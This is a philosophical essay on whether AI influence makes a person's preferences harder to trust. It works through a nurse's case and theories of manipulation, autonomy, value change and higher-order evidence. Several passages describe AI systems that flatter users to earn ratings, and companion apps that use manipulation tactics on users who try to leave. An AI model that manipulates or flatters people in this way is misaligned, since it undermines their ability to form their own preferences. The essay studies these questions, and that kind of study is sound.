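# Could AI influence make people's own preferences harder to trust?

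## What do preference, manipulation and sense of agency mean?

More than a billion people now use AI systems, many of them for advice, recommendations or companionship, and these systems can change what people believe, want and do. Philosophers have argued for decades about when one person's influence over another becomes manipulation. Computer scientists and regulators have since borrowed their terms, sometimes with different meanings.

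A nurse has worked on the same hospital ward for nine years. A year ago, when she still planned to stay in nursing until she retired, she began talking to an AI assistant every evening. At first she asked about rotas and poor sleep, and later about her manager, her patients and what else she might do with her life. Now she wants to leave nursing, and the wish feels entirely her own.

There are three separate questions here: whether the assistant changed her preference, whether she could find out if it had, and whether the change would make her preference a worse guide to what she should do. Showing that the assistant caused her preference is not enough to show that she should not act on it.

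To tell whether the assistant changed the nurse's preferences, we need to compare them with a baseline, usually the course they would have taken without it. Many nurses tire of nursing without ever talking to a chatbot. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn against using a person's initial preferences as the baseline, since people change anyway and many changes are good for them. They add that even the absence of a system is hard to define. For the nurse, it could mean a year of talking to her sister, to a rival chatbot, or to nobody, and each might have led her to want something different.

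Whether she can find out if the assistant caused her wish to leave depends on her evidence. She has her memory of the year and perhaps a chat log, but she can't observe how the year would have gone without the assistant. Even if the assistant did cause the wish, that doesn't settle whether it is a worse guide than her old preference. The assistant may have caused it by getting her to face what night shifts were doing to her health. In that case, the new preference is better informed than the old one, and the assistant's influence is no reason to trust it less.

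### Preferences, values and trust

A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. Choices and statements are imperfect evidence of it. The nurse may prefer to leave but renew her contract because of the mortgage or, dreading the conversation, tell colleagues she is staying. A value is a deeper, more lasting standard by which she judges many preferences. Hers might be to help people who are ill. That value could survive a change of career, for example if she retrained as a counsellor. The value itself could also be what changed, and that would affect much more than her job.

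She also has higher-order preferences (some papers call them "meta-preferences"), which are preferences about her own preferences, including how they may change. She might be glad to change her mind because of a good argument but hate the thought of changing it because of steady flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users about such preferences directly, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. They note that some of the answers will conflict with the platform's own interests.

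To trust a preference is to act on it without first checking where it came from. People have to do this all day, as when they make tea because they like it. Distrust in this sense is fairly mild. If the nurse distrusts her wish to leave, she checks where it came from before she resigns, and she may well keep the wish.

A person's beliefs, preferences and behaviour can each change without the others changing. Suppose a woman who works on a hospital ward talks to an AI assistant about her job. If it tells her that clinics pay as well as hospitals, she may believe it and still prefer the ward. If they talk every night about how tired she is, the ward may slowly come to look bleak to her, even if she learns no new facts all year. If it offers her a finished resignation letter on a bad evening, she may send it even though her beliefs and preferences haven't changed since that morning. A study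 that tracks only one of the three can miss changes in the others, which is why Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recorded beliefs and behaviour separately in Google DeepMind's experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

### Five ways to influence a person

Influence is any effect on what a person believes, prefers or does, compared with the baseline. Most of the moral debate is about how the influence works.

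Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. For example, an AI assistant tells a nurse the pay and hours of a school nurse and names its sources, and she looks them up. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. A manager would coerce the nurse by threatening her with a trumped-up misconduct charge unless she resigns. Persuasion and coercion are very different morally, but in both cases the nurse can see how she is being influenced.

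Deception causes a person to believe something false. In Susser and colleagues' example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house pretends that a mother is coming to visit. Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation might cite its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% fatality rate.

Manipulation is the hardest of the five to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, retells an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, repeats all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Her father could have done this without lying, and he didn't take away any of her options. People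 can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who keeps another person off a plane by bringing up real, recent crashes. They therefore treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Susser and colleagues.

Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label helps a shopper think, whereas a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is counting on people not to notice. Defenders of nudging answer that the food has to go somewhere and a surgeon has to choose some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives a good reply, which is that the need to influence people somehow doesn't justify every way of doing it. Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a packed train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival job candidate out through the closing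 doors to make the rival late for the interview.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is natural, but the definition is too narrow if "bypass" is read strictly and far too broad if it is read loosely. On the strict reading, a subliminal advert that made people drink Coke without thinking would be a clear case, if such adverts worked as legend has it. Janice's father, though, would not have manipulated her, because she weighs her guilt against her holiday before she cancels. On the looser reading, every non-rational influence counts, including two that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, graphic warnings about smoking and the smart clothes that a candidate wears to an interview.

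Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which one person tries to make another's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. In Shakespeare's play, Iago manipulates Othello in this way by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects with the example of a politician who does not care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. She seems to have manipulated them, though nothing is wrong with their new beliefs about the environment or how they formed them.

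Other philosophers explain manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor makes it plain that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient takes it. This view leaves out Iago, who puts no pressure on anybody when he drops a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion. Few defenders of the view claim that it covers every case. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but leaves unclear what the two have in common. Noggle (2026) argues in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* that all manipulation induces a mistake. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and the victim of pressure acts against her own better judgement. It is doubtful that pressure always works this way, since a parent who gives in to a nagging child for the sake of a quiet evening may be judging quite well.

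Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This definition suits advertising that uses personal data, but Klenk offers a counterexample. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plans anyway. Susser and colleagues would have to call this a failed attempt at manipulation, which is hard to accept when the adverts worked. It is also a moral problem if influence stops being manipulation once the victim discovers it, because responsibility for preventing manipulation then begins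 to shift from the manipulator to the victim.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they have to do so. An honest persuader would drop a method on learning that it showed the listener no reasons, whereas a manipulator would keep using it as long as it worked. This definition covers Janice's father, the politician and the baby adverts, but it also seems to cover the candidate's smart clothes, much ordinary selling, and parents who coax a toddler into a coat. Klenk accepts that the definition is broad and denies that manipulation is always wrong. The drawback is that calling something manipulation no longer implies that there is anything wrong with it.

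Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advises picking out the particular feature of an influence that arouses suspicion and asking whether that feature is a problem. The nurse can therefore ask whether a year of warm agreement showed her any reason to leave, and doesn't first have to decide whether it was manipulation.

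### Manipulation that nobody intends

Suppose the company behind the assistant trained it to earn high ratings, and users rate sympathy highly. So the assistant agrees warmly whenever the nurse complains, and seldom asks what she likes about her work. Nobody at the company has any view about nursing. Has she been manipulated?

On Noggle's 1996 account she has not been manipulated, unless the assistant itself has intentions, because nobody was trying to make her beliefs or feelings fall short of any ideal. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, so it gives the same result. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, thinks this is the wrong answer and explains how influence can be careless without a mind behind it, by looking at the function of the means of influence. A "watch next video" button has the function of keeping people watching, and revealing reasons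 to watch is no part of that function. The assistant's sympathy has the function of earning ratings, so on this account it is manipulative too. Influence can also bypass reason without intent, since bypassing depends on what happens in the person being influenced.

One intermediate position is that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Another is that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests something similar for law. Courts could impute intent to a system from its designers' aims, or let foreseeable effects stand in for intent, as in negligence. Carroll and colleagues point out that if we drop intent altogether, a system that is trying out actions in training and stumbles once on a covert and harmful one may count as manipulating, though this looks more like an accident. On their account, a system intends an effect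 if its behaviour reflects reasoning or planning about how the effect serves an objective. This definition makes no claim about an inner life, but they found no agreed way to measure intent in this sense.

Auditors often have only a transcript, which does not reveal intent. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, therefore defines deception in conversation as material misrepresentation, judged against a fixed set of facts, regardless of what produced it. Research on companion apps can likewise count manipulative messages without knowing what, if anything, the bots intended. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found at least one manipulation tactic in more than 37% of the conversations in which users said they were leaving.

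### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert a person's ability to deliberate, and they hold that all manipulation involves it, even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that goes against her interests. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) draws a similar contrast between Kantian and welfarist accounts of why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, while the welfarist objection is that it replaces the choices of the person who probably knows her own life best with an outsider's.

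If the assistant shames the nurse into leaving a job that was ruining her health, she suffers process harm but benefits from the outcome. If it persuades her honestly and the new career goes badly, she has no complaint about the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Most people would forgive him but still think an honest method would have been better, and outcomes alone do not easily explain that preference for honesty.

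Not everyone accepts that the process always does harm. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much everyday tact depends on it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it. Still, it is more useful for the nurse to ask about the process than the outcome, because before she resigns she can examine how she formed her preference but cannot know how the next ten years will go.

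### Sense of agency and actual control

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own choices and actions. Actual control is how far those choices depend on one's own reasoning and would change if that reasoning changed. The two usually occur together, so people treat the feeling as evidence that they have control.

A person can be manipulated without feeling that anything is wrong at the time. Susser and colleagues observe that people who later discover the manipulation feel played, like puppets, because they see that they did not understand their own motives when they decided. Coercion is different, because someone who resigns under threat knows what is making her do it.

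So the nurse can learn very little from feeling that the wish is hers, because she could feel that way whether the assistant had played no part or had steered her for a year. She could also make the opposite error. After reading an alarming article about chatbots, she might start to feel that the assistant had manipulated her into a wish she would have formed anyway in a year of talking to her sister.

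## What makes a preference a person's own?

Even if the assistant did cause the nurse's wish to leave, the wish could still be her own, since everyone gets their preferences from somewhere. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. Roughly, a person is autonomous if the preferences and values she acts on are hers, and not simply the product of other people's influence. Philosophers disagree about what makes them hers. It might be her present attitude to them, how she came to have them, or something about her circumstances and relationships.

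### Endorsing one's own desires

The best-known account based on present attitudes comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). It rests on a kind of higher-order preference that Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to determine what one does. A man has a second-order volition, for example, if he wants his desire to work, and not his desire to go to the pub, to decide what he does this evening. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, and still hope never to act on it.

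Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction and fights it, always without success. He has taken sides against the craving, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The second doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and puts him in the same class as animals and very young children. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't resist the drug either, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it of his own free will, because he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

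These addicts differ only in their attitude to the craving, so on Frankfurt's account, whether the nurse's wish to quit is her own depends on her attitude to it. The wish is fully hers if she has thought it over and wants to act on it, but not if the thought keeps coming to her at night and she wishes it would stop. She need not be enthusiastic, since Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, allows that people can accept a desire with weary resignation. He also holds that they accept most of their desires by default, without noticing.

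Gerald Dworkin defended a similar account, on which a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the desires she acts on. This is too demanding if identifying means approving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. The nurse may dislike her impatience, but it is still hers. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin dropped the requirement. According to the entry's notes, he came to require only that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire.

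If a desire needs endorsement to be mine, the endorsement seems to need endorsing too, which threatens an infinite regress. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment settles all the higher levels at once. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can refuse to discuss whether he wants to want to want it. Watson objects that second-order desires are simply more desires, and it isn't clear where they get their authority. He looks instead at what a person judges to be good. On his view, the nurse's wish is hers if it fits what she thinks worth doing with her life.

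### When someone else plants the endorsement

An influence strong enough to change what a person wants may also change what she endorses. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to love their place in it. Watson asks whether these citizens might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires, and he admits that his own account has the same problem.

Over a year of evening conversations, the assistant could have changed the nurse's view of the ward and also encouraged her to think of herself as a woman who has always put others first and now owes something to herself. If so, when she asks whether she stands behind her wish to leave, she will judge it against a self-image that came from the same conversations as the wish.

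Dworkin's early theory answered this by requiring the endorsement to have "procedural independence", which means that manipulation, deception or similar influences had not undermined the person's reflection. But to apply this condition, we must already know which influences undermine reflection and which improve it, and that is most of what we wanted to learn from the theory.

Frankfurt accepts the result. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whose addiction somebody else deliberately caused, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment. In the later lectures, he holds that how we came to be this way doesn't matter: "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves".

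Frankfurt's view is more defensible than it sounds. It holds the manipulator fully responsible too, and it doesn't require the nurse to trace her wish through her whole past, which she could never finish doing. But Frankfurt is writing about freedom and responsibility, and the nurse could be fully responsible for resigning even if it would have been wise to examine her wish to resign before acting on it.

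### Looking at how the preference arose

Other philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion because of cases in which two people have the same attitudes but came by them differently. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, retells one from Alfred Mele. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty about it and spent years making himself a good one. Paul was also a mediocre father, but he was content to be selfish. One night, scientists copy much of Pat's system of values into Paul and erase whatever competes with it. Paul wakes up puzzled that he cares so much about his daughter and so little about the new car he wanted. He thinks it over, embraces the change wholeheartedly, and takes out a large loan for her first year at an expensive college. Pat does the same for his daughter. Both men endorse their decisions, but only Pat's seems to be his own.

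One could explain the difference without looking at history by supposing that Paul can't reflect critically on his new values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that the scientists could leave that ability intact and make the new values so central to Paul's identity that he judges everything else by them.

*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) makes ownership of a preference depend on how the preference developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

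The nurse can apply Christman's test by imagining that last spring a friend had gone through the chat log with her and pointed out that the assistant took her side whenever she complained and seldom asked what she liked about her work. If she would have told the assistant to stop, her wish to leave fails the test. It may pass if she would have carried on without objecting, though it could still fail if months of sympathy had made her less inclined to think critically about what she was reading.

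In Christman's later version of the test, as Weimer describes it, a preference is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how it came about. This version is easier to use, because the nurse can read the log tonight and see how she feels. But her reaction will depend on the mind she has now, which the assistant may have changed. Paul might well thank the scientists if he were told about them. Christman himself made this objection to another philosopher's theory in 1991, arguing that conditioning can be so strong that a person still identifies with a desire after learning where it came from.

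Mele's own theory doesn't depend on how anyone would react. As Weimer reports it, a person is compelled to have a value or preference if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, and is practically unable to shed it as a result. Those capacities include rationally assessing her values and revising them. Paul's new values meet both conditions. The nurse's wish probably meets neither, since she read every message, could have argued with any of them, and might change her mind after a good month on the ward.

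An autonomous origin isn't enough to make a preference a person's own, either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction firsthand. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. She developed the desire autonomously, but she is no longer autonomous with respect to it. By the same reasoning, if the nurse had asked the assistant to help her fall out of love with nursing and then changed her mind, her original request would not guarantee that the new preference remained her own.

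### Nobody passes a strict test

Treating every preference formed by bypassing a person's judgement as not their own would rule out far too many preferences. Bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can affect a decision without involving the person's judgement, and De Marco notes that the leading defenders of these theories reject such a simple rule. Upbringing is a harder case. Parents teach children to value honesty or hard work long before the children can assess either. Suppose the nurse went into nursing because her mother was a nurse and praised her for looking after her little brothers. Her old preference for staying might then fail a strict test at least as badly as her new one.

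Christman agrees that no person is self-made. Most upbringings pass his test, because most adults would not have resisted theirs if they had paid attention to it. But upbringing also shapes what a person is disposed to resist, so a lifetime of skilful manipulation may pass just as easily. Christman himself warns that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent life plan that she would go on developing by herself.

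Defenders of historical theories have responded by adding conditions that come in degrees. They ask how large the change was, how easily the person could undo it, and whether she had what the philosopher John Martin Fischer calls a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter the new attitude through her character and practical reasoning. Paul thought for a while before he took out the loan, but with values the scientists had given him. According to De Marco, nobody has yet fully worked out what a fair opportunity would be in a case like this. Mele suggests how Paul could come to own his new values in time. Suppose he always valued his own happiness, the scientists didn't change that, and after a year he finds that his children make him happier than anything else. He can then support the new values with one he had before the scientists intervened.

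Philosophers developed these conditions for cases of brainwashing and brain surgery, and they fit chatbot influence poorly. Mele's most recent condition, which De Marco quotes, applies only to people whose values change suddenly and radically, so it doesn't cover a preference that shifts a little every evening for a year. Even if some of the assistant's flattery bypassed the nurse's judgement, the shift on any one evening may have been too small to matter under these theories, and she may have passed up hundreds of chances to reflect on the change.

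The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy distinguishes two standards. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible, independent person, and any plausible account must grant it to most adults. Ideal autonomy is complete freedom from manipulative and self-distorting influences, and perhaps nobody has it. The strict historical tests describe ideal autonomy, so failing them puts the nurse in the same position as everyone else.

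### Wanting only what seems attainable

Preferences can also go wrong without a manipulator. Jon Elster uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that for Elster the process is unconscious, and the fox turns away from his old preference because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant. This is different from losing interest in the grapes after learning something new about them.

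The nurse's wish to leave might be like this. Perhaps she really wanted to do the same job with enough staff, but lost hope of that after years of understaffed shifts and found it easier to decide that nursing had never suited her than to go on being disappointed. In that case, an assistant could affect what she wants without discussing whether nursing is worthwhile, just by making better staffing seem hopeless or a new career seem easy. If the hospital hired more nurses and her wish to leave vanished, that would be some evidence that she had adapted to what seemed possible.

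Theorists disagree about whether adaptive preferences are a person's own. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed for years with a violent husband and regarded the abuse as part of a woman's lot. Many theorists treat such preferences as clear failures of autonomy. Marilyn Friedman replies that a woman could in principle decide to stay after critically comparing her options, and that this would be enough to make her choice autonomous. Uma Narayan warns against treating women in constraining traditions as dupes. The Sufi Pirzadi women she writes about live in seclusion and veil in public. They see clearly that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them.

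### Other people as a condition of autonomy

These cases come from feminist work on relational autonomy, which starts from the fact that people never choose in isolation. Some of this work claims only that relationships and social conditions affect a person's ability to govern herself. Parents, teachers and friends help her develop it, and bad relationships or oppressive conditions can stunt it. Frankfurt and Christman could both accept this. Other work makes the more controversial claim that social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the important choices in her life, so a slave lacks autonomy even if he is content. By this standard, the nurse's autonomy depends less on her chat log than on whether she could afford to resign and whether there is another hospital near enough for her to work at.

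A theory can also restrict what an autonomous person may want. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband likes, moves cities for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems to endorse all this wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt would have to call her autonomous. Strongly substantive theories don't count any preference for subservience as autonomous. Weaker ones require the person to have a certain attitude to herself, such as self-respect. Andrea Westlund requires a person to be ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them, so even a deferential wife can be autonomous if she is ready to answer for her deference.

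Westlund's condition is useful in the nurse's case because an assistant that always agrees with her never makes her justify anything, but her sister might. If the nurse can explain to a sceptical sister why she wants to leave, and takes the objections seriously, her wish has passed a test it never faced in a year of friendly conversation.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that theories which define autonomy as requiring good social conditions lead to perverse conclusions. People often appeal to autonomy to stop others from interfering in their lives "for their own good". One danger of these theories is that oppressed people wouldn't count as autonomous, and so would lose that protection when they may need it most.

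### Ammann's Value Change Problem

All these theories classify preferences that a person already has. Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), starts with the system that influences those preferences. Her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, rests on the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that developers must make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. She calls this the Value Change Problem.

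Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe the process by which values change, much as political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it came to power. She avoids judging the new values themselves, because a change of values also changes the standard of judgement. If the nurse retrains as a counsellor, she may look back on the ward as a waste of her best years, but if she stays, she may see her wish to leave as a bad patch, and she wouldn't be a neutral judge in either case.

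Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he hears what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system starts recommending jazz videos, and a few weeks later is obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, based on how far each person determined the process and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is mixed because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing that made it harder to stop.

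The nurse's case falls between Daniel's and Finley's. She started the conversations herself and could have closed the app on any evening. But she used it for help with rotas and poor sleep, not because she suspected there was a better life outside nursing.

### The wrong of preventing change

Preventing a change in someone's preferences can be as wrong as causing one. Ammann asks us to imagine a society that arbitrarily stops people from pursuing interests that might change their values. Most of us would call it authoritarian, even if it never instilled any preferences. She also argues, adapting John Stuart Mill, that people should keep the freedom to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

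An AI system could restrict that freedom without anyone intending it. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, which happens when people replace a rich value with a simple explicit measure and then stop noticing what the measure leaves out. For example, students who care about learning start to care about grades instead. An AI system can pursue such a measure more thoroughly than a person would. A recruiter reading applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise the firm has been looking for the wrong thing, but a system that scores applications against fixed criteria will pass over that candidate every time. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to suit a man's existing tastes may keep him from finding one that would change those tastes.

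Suppose the nurse had told the assistant in her first week that she meant to stay in nursing until she retired, and it had treated this as a fixed goal. Whenever she had doubts, it offered tips on sleep and on handling her manager. A year later she would still want to stay, and a researcher who compared her preferences before and after would find no change. But if she would have changed her mind without the assistant, it would still have influenced her.

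### Objections to Ammann

Ammann also made the argument in a series of online posts, and some readers rejected its starting point. One said that a person's true values, the things she wants for their own sake, never change, or at least that she would never want them to. On this view, what Ammann calls value change is only a change in how she pursues those values. The nurse, for example, has always wanted to relieve suffering and has changed her mind about where to do it.

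This may be right about some cases, but it doesn't remove the problem. The same reader conceded that real people are confused about their values, and that these values drift. The nurse has no list of her true values, so an assistant could mislead her about them even if they never changed. The reader also suggested that our fixed values include standards for how our other preferences should change. If so, we would still need to know what those standards are, and Ammann's criterion is one proposal for what they are.

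Another reader thought Ammann makes value change sound too sinister, since people take on the values of every new group they join, at first as a kind of mask, and usually this does no harm. The reader's other examples show how hard it is to separate legitimate from illegitimate value change. Antidepressants can change what a person cares about by acting directly on the brain, and few people would call that illegitimate if she chose to take them. But she may not foresee what they will do to her, so her consent doesn't settle everything. Another example is a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it one per cent more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so a person could reach a terrible result through steps she freely chose. Ammann accepts that self-determination is only part of a full account.

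A further objection is that some changes are acceptable even though the person can't stop them halfway, just as it can be reasonable to cross a rope bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Perhaps the test should be whether the person would approve of the change if they were wiser and better informed. Ammann replies that a person may have no single wiser self, and that we don't know what such a self would approve of. She admits that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She would rather lose some good changes than let anyone change people's preferences by claiming to know what they would want if they were wiser.

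### Four cases compared

Imagine four ways in which the nurse might have come to want to leave:

- **Open argument:** the assistant gives her evidence about pay, hours and health, and she checks it.
- **Flattery:** it praises her insight and courage whenever she complains about the ward.
- **A curated feed:** for months an app shows her videos of cheerful people who have left nursing.
- **A planted desire:** overnight, by a method that gives her no chance to consider it, someone gives her a passion for making furniture, and she now loves it.

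| Is the preference hers? | Open argument | Flattery | Curated feed | Planted desire she loves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Yes, if she endorses it | Yes, if she endorses it | Yes, if she endorses it | Yes |
| No resistance (Christman, 1991) | Yes | Not if she would have resisted, or if praise dulled her reflection | Not if she would have resisted on seeing how the feed worked | Not if she would have resisted it at the time |
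| No alienation (Christman, later) | Yes | Yes, if she can accept how it arose | Yes, if she can accept how it arose | Probably |
| No bypassing (Mele) | Yes | Usually, since she could weigh the praise | Usually, if she can still shed it | Not at first, if she can't shed it |
| Answerability (Westlund) | Yes, if she will answer for it | Doubtful if she avoids challenge | Doubtful if she avoids challenge | Possibly |
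| Self-determination (Ammann) | Legitimate | Depends on whether she could change course | Mixed | Illegitimate |

The theories disagree most sharply about planted desires, which no current AI system could produce overnight. Flattery and curated feeds are much more common, and whether the preferences they influence are a person's own usually depends on facts about that person. For example, two nurses could read the same flattering messages, and one might laugh at them while the other stops talking to anyone who disagrees with her.

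## When does a preference's origin give a reason to doubt it?

The nurse's wish to leave could be fully her own and still be a mistake. If she learns that the assistant did cause the wish, does that give her a reason to doubt it? Philosophers have mostly asked this question about beliefs, where it is easier to answer because a belief can be true or false.

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments.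 This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that affected the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Many causes of beliefs are relevant. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

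Upbringing affects most people's beliefs about religion, politics and morality, so if every irrelevant influence were a reason to give up a belief, people would have to give up most of what they think. But some irrelevant influences do matter. For example, someone who discovers that a hypnotist gave him a belief has a reason to doubt it.

### Evidence that one has made a mistake

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people could ignore such discoveries. In his view, if Cohen has good arguments for the distinction, they are as good as they were before he thought about Harvard, and he was lucky that Oxford taught him the truth.

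Vavova replies that this leaves out higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person has reasoned or how good her other evidence is. If a woman learns that someone hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt the belief, even though she has learned nothing about Maine.

Her main example is an experiment in which volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy on the way home. Then the experimenters email to say that the video contained subliminal cues for half the volunteers, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't say who was in which half.

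The volunteer may have been in the half that got no cues and read the data correctly. But she can't reassure herself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she therefore escaped the cues. That argument relies on her judgement that pet therapy works, which the email gave her reason to doubt. The experimenter may also have been primed at some point, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the volunteer knows there is a 50% chance that she was primed herself. A 70% chance should worry the volunteer much more than a 30% chance, but even 30% would be some reason to worry.

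Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on their arguments and evidence for it. They don't have to prove that they are reliable before believing anything.

On this principle, Cohen probably should be less confident. He thought Harvard was as good a place as Oxford to learn philosophy. If he was right, and students at the two still came to opposite conclusions, something other than good argument was probably influencing at least one group, and it could have been his. He would have had more reason to trust his own view if W. V. Quine, who rejected the distinction at Harvard, had been enormously charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford had been dull, because he could then reasonably have suspected that Harvard students were more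 likely than he was to be swayed by a teacher's personality.

### Does this lead to scepticism about everything?

White doubts that a belief's origin matters in its own right. According to DiPaolo and Simpson's *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (2016), he thinks Cohen should instead be troubled that intelligent, well-informed philosophers disagree with him. Any remaining worry is the sceptic's general one that we can't show our own thinking to be reliable, which applies to every belief.

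White's first point doesn't cover every case. Vavova imagines a dictator who has brainwashed everybody, so that nobody disagrees. A citizen who found out would still have reason to doubt her beliefs. White's second point is harder to answer. If we may trust our reasoning only when we have independent grounds for trusting it, we can't trust our senses or memory, because we would have to use them to find those grounds. Vavova avoids this by requiring doubt only when there is a positive reason to suspect a mistake. The sceptic shows that we could be wrong about everything, but gives no evidence that we are.

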